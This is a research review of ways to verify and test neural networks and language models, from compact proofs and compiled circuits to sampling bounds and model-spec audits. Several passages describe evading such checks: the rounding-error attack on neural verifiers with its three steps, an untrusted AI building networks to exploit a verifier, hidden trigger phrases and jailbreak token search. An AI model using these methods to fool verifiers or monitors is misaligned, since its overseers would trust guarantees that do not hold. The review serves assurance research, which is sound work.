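Gross and colleagues found that their networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the order of the sequence hardly matters. One of their shortcuts uses sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To show that the network gives the right answer for (5, 12, 40, 9), it is enough to show this for simpler sequences such as (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 40, 12, 9). This works because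 attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them would alone.

They wrote 102 verifiers that used the explanation to different degrees. The table gives results for four of them, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
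| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Even with the 95.3% guarantee, a network could be wrong on up to about 790,000 sequences, although the networks actually failed on far fewer.

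The last two rows differ because the verifier combines worst cases differently. Suppose the total score is f + g, and both depend on a number y. If y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10, and if y = 2, f is 10 and g is 0. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives 0, because those values occur at different values of y. The better method moves the part of g that depends on y into f before finding the lowest value, which gives the correct answer of 10 here.

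### When the explanation is wrong

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that a verifier can also take the explanation as an input. Their networks had one hidden layer. Each network received two rearrangements of five objects (there are 120 possible rearrangements) and had to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combined them.

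Their verifier goes through four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, calculate how far the idealised network's score for the correct answer exceeds its next highest score.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the top score in the idealised network leads by 5 and no score in the real network differs from its idealised value by more than 2, the same score must lead by at least 1 in the real network. The explanation shortens the proof because it implies a symmetry between pairs, so one run of the idealised network completes the second step for all 14,400 pairs.

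A false explanation produces an idealised network that is too far from the real one, so few pairs pass the last step, but it can't produce a false guarantee. Nobody therefore has to trust the explanation, which matters if an AI system writes it.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Testing every pair took 2.20 seconds per network on average, and their verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but 0% for about half, even though the networks were almost always right. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation the verifier was based on. A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

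A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound is only weak evidence against it, since the verifier may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods and judged compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of the qualities that make a scientific explanation good. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for rearrangements. So far, researchers have had to design each verifier by hand for one simple task.

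### How errors grow

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is that small, unexplained errors compound. Their networks calculate attention by multiplying several matrices. The product is very close to a much simpler matrix, so a verifier can replace it with little loss. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

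A rule for combining errors appears in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which extends compact proofs towards language models. Let f be a component of the original network and g its readable replacement. By the time a signal reaches this component, the original network has the value a and the readable version has the slightly different value b. The difference between their outputs is

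f(a) − g(b) = [f(a) − f(b)] + [f(b) − g(b)].

The first bracket is the error that f receives and passes on. If f can stretch any difference between two inputs by a factor of at most K, this part is at most K times the error received. The second bracket is the new error that g introduces. So

total error after a component ≤ K × (error received) + (new error).

Suppose a model has ten components in a row and each introduces an error of at most 0.01. If no component amplifies the error it receives, K is 1 and the total is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If each component can double the error it receives, the limit after each one is 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and so on, reaching

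0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23.

The proofs about individual components are equally good in both cases, but the limit on the whole model's error is about 100 times larger in the second. To bring that limit back down to 0.1, each component's own error would have to be below 0.0001. If each component halves the error it receives, however, the total error stays below 0.02 no matter how many components there are.

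*Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the rule to a crosscoder, a network trained to use one shared list of features to describe what happens in many layers of a model. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would remove the need to write each proof by hand. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer but uninformative for the whole model.

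The proof is easier when one feature accounts for most of the signal at each unit. Adding a penalty during training raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The larger share reduces the new error introduced at each layer, but we still can't obtain the bound for the whole model.

### Matching each output to the next input

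A proof about a component assumes something about its inputs. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that if a component's input lies in an assumed set, its output lies in a guaranteed set. They then check that this guaranteed set falls within the set assumed for the next component. If this holds at every step, and the first assumption covers the model's whole input domain, then the last component's guarantee holds for every input in that domain. The composition rule for ordinary software works the same way, with the intermediate condition serving as one part's guarantee and the next part's assumption.

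If one proof shows that the first component's output stays between −3 and 3, but the second component's proof covers only inputs between −2 and 2, the two proofs establish nothing about the pair. A more precise calculation might show that the first output stays between −1.9 and 1.9. Otherwise, someone could extend the second proof to cover −3 to 3, but this may widen the second component's output range beyond what the third component's proof covers. In an agent, where the model's output becomes part of its next input, the guarantee about the last component's output must also satisfy the first proof's assumption about its input.

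In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) propose a chain like this for language models. They study readable stand-ins for parts of each layer. Only a few units in a stand-in are active at a time, and each unit has a label such as "workplace culture". For GPT-2, they prove limits on how far each stand-in's output can be from the values it is meant to reproduce, across a region containing reworded versions of a sentence. The limits are looser in later layers. Deliberate searches also found larger errors there, so imprecise proofs aren't the only reason.

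Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced its proved limit by about 90%, but the guarantees for individual layers still don't combine into one for the whole model. Verifiers can't track the region of possible inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sample inputs. Nobody has proved that these regions contain everything the layers can receive, and the region for the retrained stand-in's layer was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the language model itself to tighten the match, but the resulting proof would apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

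Running all the stand-ins together creates another gap. A stand-in may be accurate when it receives the original network's values, but in a fully replaced model it receives the outputs of other stand-ins. The regions would have to be large enough to cover the errors in those outputs too.

### Routes around the explained parts

Suppose someone proves that one component of a model removes passwords from whatever passes through it. The model could still reveal a password through a connection that bypasses that component. Transformers have many such connections, because each layer has direct access to the outputs of all earlier layers. A proof about the whole model must therefore show that every route from input to output either passes through an explained part or has a limited effect.

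The networks that find the largest number have a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. This path barely affects their answers, so the explanation mostly ignores it, but a proof has to account for it. Gross and colleagues had to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage. One of their strategies guaranteed 63% accuracy with a careful limit on the direct path's effect, but only about 0.0003% with a cruder limit.

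They could list every route because the networks have only one layer. In a larger model, a readable description may also omit something without anyone noticing. Ladner and Althoff warn that a stand-in with too few features might never represent an unsafe feature, however accurately it reproduces the rest. So besides listing the components it can explain, the developer has to account for what is left when those components are removed.

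### Testing an explanation without proving it

Researchers can test an explanation on samples when they can't prove it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions, which they call axioms. They divide the network and the explanation into matching steps, then translate between the network's internal numbers and the explanation's symbols. The axioms require that:

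- each step of the explanation, starting from the network's own previous state, gives the network's next state;
- the explanation, run from the beginning, gives the same state as the network at every step;
- replacing any one component with the matching step of the explanation leaves the network's output unchanged;
- replacing all the components up to any point also leaves the output unchanged.

Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test data. They apply the axioms to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In their explanation, the first part of the network reads the clauses and the second tries different combinations of true and false values for the variables.

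Testing the components one at a time isn't enough here either, because failure rates can add up. If each of 100 steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known earlier analysis of a network that does modular addition tested its parts but not the chain. Testing the chain directly avoids this problem, but the result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Palumbo and colleagues also say that their axioms may not be sufficient in every case.

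Causal tests change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to a binary number. A theoretical program for this task copies a digit, checks whether all the digits to its right are 1, and flips the copied digit if they are. The first digit of 011 flips, giving 100, because both digits to its right are 1, while the first digit of 010 stays 0 because the last digit is 0. If the network follows the program, replacing its internal record of this check for 011 with the one for 010 should change the first digit of the answer from 1 to 0.

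For 16-digit numbers, the network's output matched the prediction in 96% to 98% of such swaps, depending on which operation Lu and colleagues tested. When they deliberately used the wrong rule for the final step, agreement on that step was 52% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also found that being able to read a value from the network doesn't show the network uses it. Simple classifiers identified each value with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping the parts of the signal the classifiers relied on gave the predicted output only 68% to 82% of the time.

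This is good evidence that the networks use something like the theoretical program. It doesn't explain why some swaps failed, or show that the networks follow the program on inputs outside the test. Causal tests can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues repeated another group's tests on a network that could not have worked in the way the tests were meant to confirm, and the results still supported the same conclusion.

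### Certifying that an explanation is stable

An explanation can also depend too heavily on the examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a circuit-finding method many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. They keep a component if it appears in the circuit in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent in more than that share. Otherwise, they make no decision about it. If each run leaves out each example with probability p, the decisions they do make are guaranteed, at a stated confidence level, to survive up to

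r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

The certified circuits were often smaller and more accurate. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, the method kept units that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, since a circuit-finding method that ignored its examples and always returned the same wrong circuit would be perfectly stable. Hadad and colleagues' certificates do guarantee faithfulness over a region of inputs.

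A stability certificate also doesn't guarantee that an explanation will stay the same when the input changes slightly. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which replacing one word with a synonym changed the most active labels from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Someone using those labels to screen requests would have let the reworded request through. Some of this instability may come from the language model, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases after a similar one-word substitution.

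### Estimating the average instead of the worst case

The worst-case rule treats all errors as if they pushed in the same direction. If ten errors of 0.01 are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and not amplified, their total is typically about 0.01 × √10, or 0.03, rather than 0.1. A heuristic argument makes estimates like this from the structure of the network, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. The estimate may be wrong, so the argument isn't a proof, but the estimate also doesn't come from running the network on samples.

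Gross and colleagues suggest using heuristic arguments to deal with compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has made explanations of this kind its main research programme. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, describes a plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train against the predicted failures.

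Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, noting that mathematicians and physicists nearly always end up explaining the surprising patterns they find. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a training process could search for explanations as it searches for capable networks. He thinks this is less likely than not, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

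ARC also conjectures that, for every problem, estimates based on explanations improve faster with extra computation than the best estimates based on testing. The statement gives no results for a large model. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can yet predict, without running a current language model, how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems.

The main objection to average-case arguments also applies to compact proofs, because an average can be accurate even if the model has a rare failure that someone could trigger deliberately. A guarantee on the average rules out every failure only if the failure rate it allows is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. That probability is about one in 16.8 million for an input of four numbers, but for a long prompt it is far too small for such a guarantee to be practical.

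Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare failure directly, but the estimate may be wrong if it treats related quantities as independent. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 internal units are all active, and each is active half the time. If the units are independent, the model misbehaves on about one input in a million. If a trigger phrase that appears in one input in a thousand activates them all, the model misbehaves at least a thousand times as often. The estimate would be accurate only if the explanation included the trigger, which the developer doesn't know about.

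## What does formal verification of compiled parts establish?

Formal verification of a compiled part establishes that the part meets its specification on a stated domain, if everything the proof relies on is correct. Guarantees for trained networks are weak wherever nobody can explain what a part does. A developer can avoid this for some parts by writing them as programs, because a program has an exact meaning from the start. A compiler can then translate the program into network weights, or the developer can run it as code in place of a learned component.

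### From a program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They wanted networks whose workings they knew in advance, so that researchers could test whether interpretability methods find the right explanation.

One example program calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". Tracr lists the values that each step could produce, which it can do because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. It then translates each step separately. The step that checks whether a symbol is "x" becomes a feed-forward network, and the step that takes the average becomes an attention head. Tracr then arranges these pieces in layers and gives each variable its own place in the vector that the layers share, so that no piece can overwrite another's result. In this example the vector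 has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current symbol is "x", and one holds the fraction.

Tracr's translation isn't always exact. It implements a step that turns one category into another as a lookup table in a feed-forward network, but it approximates functions of continuous quantities with straight-line segments. The networks are also wasteful, because every variable has its own place in the shared vector. Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that shrank this vector, and the compressed networks dropped some variables and stored others in overlapping directions. A proof about the original program would not automatically apply to the compressed network.

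The weights that Tracr compiles from RASP programs are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train another model to turn them back into RASP. More than 70% of the decompiled programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. But Tracr only works if someone can write the program, and nobody knows how to write programs for most of what a language model does.

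### Three ways to verify a circuit

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, put programs into a trained model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a single-author preprint. The main task is closing quotations, which OpenAI's small circuit also does. Somani describes three settings for verification:

- *Direct verification.* A solver receives the equations of the circuit itself. This worked for a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs.
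- *Verification through a surrogate.* If the circuit is too hard to encode, a small ReLU network learns to imitate it, and the solver compares a proposed program with this surrogate.
- *Verified distillation.* The program replaces part of the model and does that part's work when the model runs.

A proof about a surrogate holds for the circuit only where the two agree, but the method is still useful for refuting explanations. One proposed program for closing quotations matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input for which the program gave a double quotation mark and the circuit gave a single one.

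### Installing a program in a model of GPT-2's size

Attention is hard for solvers because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Before trying to verify any of the model, Somani therefore simplified its attention weights and activation functions, then used fine-tuning to remove its layer normalisation with very little loss of performance.

Somani first looked for small circuits that the model had already learned, choosing them on one set of prompts and testing them on fresh ones. In the final round, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. A circuit for closing square or curly brackets was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Both tasks need the same simple algorithm of finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so a simple task doesn't guarantee that the model has a small circuit for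 it.

Somani then built a circuit instead by replacing two attention heads with short programs. Each program uses the symbols and their positions to determine where to copy information from, but the information still passes through learned weights. Retraining the whole model made it choose correctly on every prompt, but it still did so after both programs were removed. Without those two heads, the original model could already answer 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly through a backup route, and retraining extended that route to the other 24.

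To prevent this, Somani froze every weight outside the programs and trained only weights that have no effect when the programs are absent. The model without its programs is then the same before and after training, so training can't create a new route around them.

One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary for the circuit. The final circuit has three connections. They run from the input symbols to the model's first feed-forward network, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the output scores. The feed-forward network is still a learned component. For each prompt, the calculation reduces to exact fractions, and checking all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. The verifier established four properties:

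1. The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a reference program on every prompt.
2. Changes that a stated rule classes as irrelevant to the task don't alter the choice.
3. Every connection is necessary, since removing any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
4. The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

The fourth property has a short proof. The score for each quotation mark is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, plus a constant. Let uᵢ be the weights for the chosen mark, vᵢ the weights for the other mark, and m the chosen mark's lead. If each number changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|, so the choice can't change as long as

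m > ε Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|.

For example, if the sum is 40 and the lead is 0.6, the choice stays the same under any change smaller than 0.015. The smallest limit Somani found for any of the 1,280 prompts was about this size. These limits apply to changes in the circuit's internal numbers, and don't guarantee that the choice stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

### What the quotation certificate leaves out

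Checking the first property doesn't require a solver, because someone could run the circuit on all 1,280 prompts. Somani accepts this but argues that verification adds exact arithmetic and covers a continuous range of internal changes. The certificate does not cover other prompts, and a solver found a counterexample among very short inputs outside the list.

The certificate also compares only two possible outputs, the single and the double quotation mark, so the circuit would pass even if the model gave a third symbol a higher score than either.

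A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the circuit running alone, with the contributions of all other connections set to zero. In use, the rest of the model also contributes to the output scores. The full model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, but this is a test result rather than part of the proof. The backup route also remains, and with both programs removed, the finished model still chooses correctly on 1,256 prompts, so the programs affect its choice on only 24. If a developer installed a verified safety check in the same way, the proof would not show that the model's behaviour depended on the check.

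Somani doesn't claim to have verified the original model or shown that its attention heads worked like the programs that replaced them. The bracket task remains unverified at this scale.

### Programs written together with their proofs

Somani's programs are short rules for directing attention. Replacing more of a model would require far more code, too much to prove correct by hand. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models could write both the code and the proof.

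Each task gives the model a formal specification. For example, one task is to add two binary numbers written as lists of digits. If both lists contain only 0s and 1s, the specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two numbers. The model can use any algorithm. A proof checker accepts or rejects the answer. If the answer is rejected, the model receives any error messages and tries again, up to five attempts on most tasks.

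| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The figures of 27% to 82% that Tegmark quotes combine the results of nine models. This fairly measures what a developer could achieve, because the proof checker identifies the successful answers.

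Part of the gap between languages is probably due to how much each proof covers. Dafny's whole numbers have no size limit, while a Verus proof must show that numbers never get too large for the computer to store. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that language models were trained on less Verus code, and on Lean that was mostly mathematics rather than software.

These results are from September 2025, and current models would probably do better. On a related task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best single-model score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, which tests whether models can complete and repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. Dalek Bench is closer to real software development, since most vericoding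 tasks ask for a single function and have solutions under 100 lines.

Better models won't help if the specification is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. These specifications were for familiar tasks such as sorting and arithmetic, which are much easier to define than harmful advice.

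### What the proof relies on

A proof about a compiled part applies to the running model only if six other things are right. Together they make up the trusted base:

- *Specification:* it says what the developer wants.
- *Proof checker:* it accepts only valid proofs.
- *Compiler:* the code that runs does the same thing as the code in the proof.
- *Arithmetic:* rounding doesn't change a result that the proof derived with exact numbers.
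- *Hardware:* the processor and memory behave as the proof assumes.
- *Boundary:* the unverified parts of the model, including the neural ones, supply the inputs that the proof assumes and use the outputs as intended.

*What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually clear list of the assumptions behind the proofs of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines that start the system are correct. They also assume that the hardware works correctly and that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through timing, such as when an attacker works out a secret from how long an operation takes.

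Developers can reduce the trusted base over time. *seL4*, the paper that reported the original proof, assumed that the compiler was correct. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now checks the compiled code against the source, so developers no longer have to trust the compiler. But no proof can rule out a cosmic ray changing a value in memory. The seL4 developers worry much less about the proof checker, because a separate small program can repeat its checks.

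### Where verified software has failed

Most of the bugs researchers have found in verified software were just outside the verified parts. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Csmith found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

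One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of its bugs were in the unverified code that first reads a program. One of them produced compiled code that treated −1 as not smaller than a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of this stage.

Two other bugs arose because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one, so CompCert could use −44,432 where the lowest possible value is −32,768. In practice another program, the assembler, caught the error.

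Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, the part of a compiler that makes code faster. They reported 124 bugs in the same stage of the two main open-source compilers. They spent about six years of processor time on testing, and CompCert's development version was the only compiler they could not get to generate wrong code.

A correctness proof may still allow the compiler to fail without producing any output. According to a reader's comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith later found cases that made CompCert stop with an internal error.

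Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. One server assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't.
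- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification failed to guarantee that a system would carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in mature unverified systems. The 16 bugs they did find were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. A testing tool focused on these components could detect 13 of the bugs automatically. Developers of verified software should therefore test the code around the proof especially thoroughly.

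### When rounding breaks a proof

Verification of neural networks has an additional weakness because most verifiers treat the networks' calculations as exact. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

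Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could use this. They studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with a verifier that claims to prove that no small change to an image will alter its classification. Their attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
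2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments, of less than a millionth of the pixel range, until rounding tips the network into the wrong answer.

The network misclassifies the resulting image even though the verifier has ruled this out. The attack worked against several standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Each rounds differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search for separate images for each.

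An attacker who can also choose the network's weights has an easier job. Jia and Rinard built networks for which a second verifier gave wrong results. This is a problem for proof-carrying code because an untrusted AI could design a network to exploit a verifier that ignores rounding.

Developers can fix the problem by including a proven limit on rounding error in the verification, or by using whole-number arithmetic, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do. In Somani's check, which relies partly on measurement, the running model's scores differed from the exact calculation by at most about one part in 100 million, but no proof covers every processor that might run the model.

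### The boundary with neural parts

Verified software usually has a documented interface with the unverified systems around it. An engineer can look up whether a network might deliver a message twice, for example, and write a test for it. But when a compiled program replaces part of a language model, it receives long lists of numbers from the remaining learned components, and nobody has specified what those numbers should be.

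Somani avoids this problem by calculating exactly what the learned feed-forward network produces for each of the 1,280 prompts. On any other prompt, the program might copy from the right position but get the wrong information. A developer could add a guard that uses the program only for prompts on the list and the original attention head for all others. The program would then run only on prompts the proof covers, but the rest of the model would remain unverified.

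## What can a search for misbehaviour show?

A search for misbehaviour can prove that a model breaks its specification by finding one counterexample. Finding none proves that the model meets the specification only if the search covered every input in the domain. Nobody has proofs about most of what a language model does, so developers still depend on searches for those behaviours. When a search finds no misbehaviour, the value of that result depends on how the testers chose their inputs.

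### Checking every input

An exhaustive search runs the model on every input in a finite domain. If every output is acceptable, the search is itself a proof for that domain. The calendar network in *Spec2Weights* covers the years 1600 to 2399, which contain 292,194 dates, so a computer could easily check every answer against a reliable calendar.

Testing every possible text prompt quickly becomes impossible as prompts get longer. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are 50,257⁴, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸, prompts of exactly four tokens. A computer that tested a million prompts a second would need about 200,000 years to test them all, and adding a fifth token would multiply that time by 50,257.

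Chatbots usually pick each token at random, using probabilities that the model calculates, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Testing every possible prompt once could therefore miss an unacceptable reply that appears only on the thousandth attempt.

### What a clean random sample allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in real use, and testers draw n inputs at random from that same use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

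3/n.

A million trials without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million, so a billion uses could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. That might be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day.

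The rule assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the model stays the same afterwards. The first assumption can fail overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak, because users may then send thousands of copies of a prompt that nobody would have typed by chance.

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

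Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could count bug fixes as evidence of reliability. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

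Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for real time to pass. But someone must also decide whether each answer is acceptable. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and this is a serious problem when judging whether advice is harmful.

### Looking for failures on purpose

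An adversarial search concentrates on inputs that seem likely to cause a failure. It can find far more failures per trial than random testing, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply if it finds none. In that case, the developer learns only that a particular method, with a particular budget, found no failures.

One such method optimises the input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) adapts a technique for finding jailbreaks. It picks a position in the prompt, calculates which tokens there would most increase the model's score for the unwanted output, tries one of them, and repeats. This requires access to the model's weights. Wu and Hilton also cite evidence that training a model to resist one search method generally gives it little protection against others, so passing one kind of search is weak evidence that the model would pass the others.

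An automated auditor is a language model that tests another by holding a conversation with it. The auditor starts from a short description of a situation and can adapt its messages to the replies. A third model then reads the transcript and judges the behaviour. This method can explore long conversations that no fixed list of prompts would contain, but it tests the model only on the messages the auditor generates.

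Testers can also compare models and concentrate on the inputs where their responses differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Testers can therefore use disagreement to choose, with little effort, which scenarios people should review. The disagreements also exposed places where the specifications contradicted themselves or were too vague to determine the right response.

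This kind of comparison can miss disagreements that a solver searching the whole domain would find. It also can't reveal a fault that all the models share, such as one a distilled model inherited from its original.

### Auditing models against published rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies' models follow the companies' own rules. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, and collected answers from 16 models.

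In their main comparison, Ahmed and colleagues used each company's model both to answer the prompts and to judge the answers against that company's document. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is harder to interpret because its document was a set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers.

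Some of the reported violations were questionable. One of OpenAI's rules required the model to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges penalised several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this might save someone's life. A reported violation may therefore come from a flaw in the model, the judge or the specification, and someone has to read the case to find out which.

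*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, published in March 2026. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. In one prompt, the developer instructs the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. The reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

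GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation arises. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

These results are useful for comparing models. They also show that GPT-5.4 Thinking does not follow the Model Spec on every input, provided that at least one of the failures was graded correctly. A perfect score would have shown much less, because 596 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.5% even if the prompts had been a random sample of real use.

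### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a random sample. One method, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, which happens in one prompt in a million. If testers put the word in half of their prompts, it appears 500,000 times as often as in real use, so they count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. Half of the trials fail, so the estimated failure rate is ½ × 1/500,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

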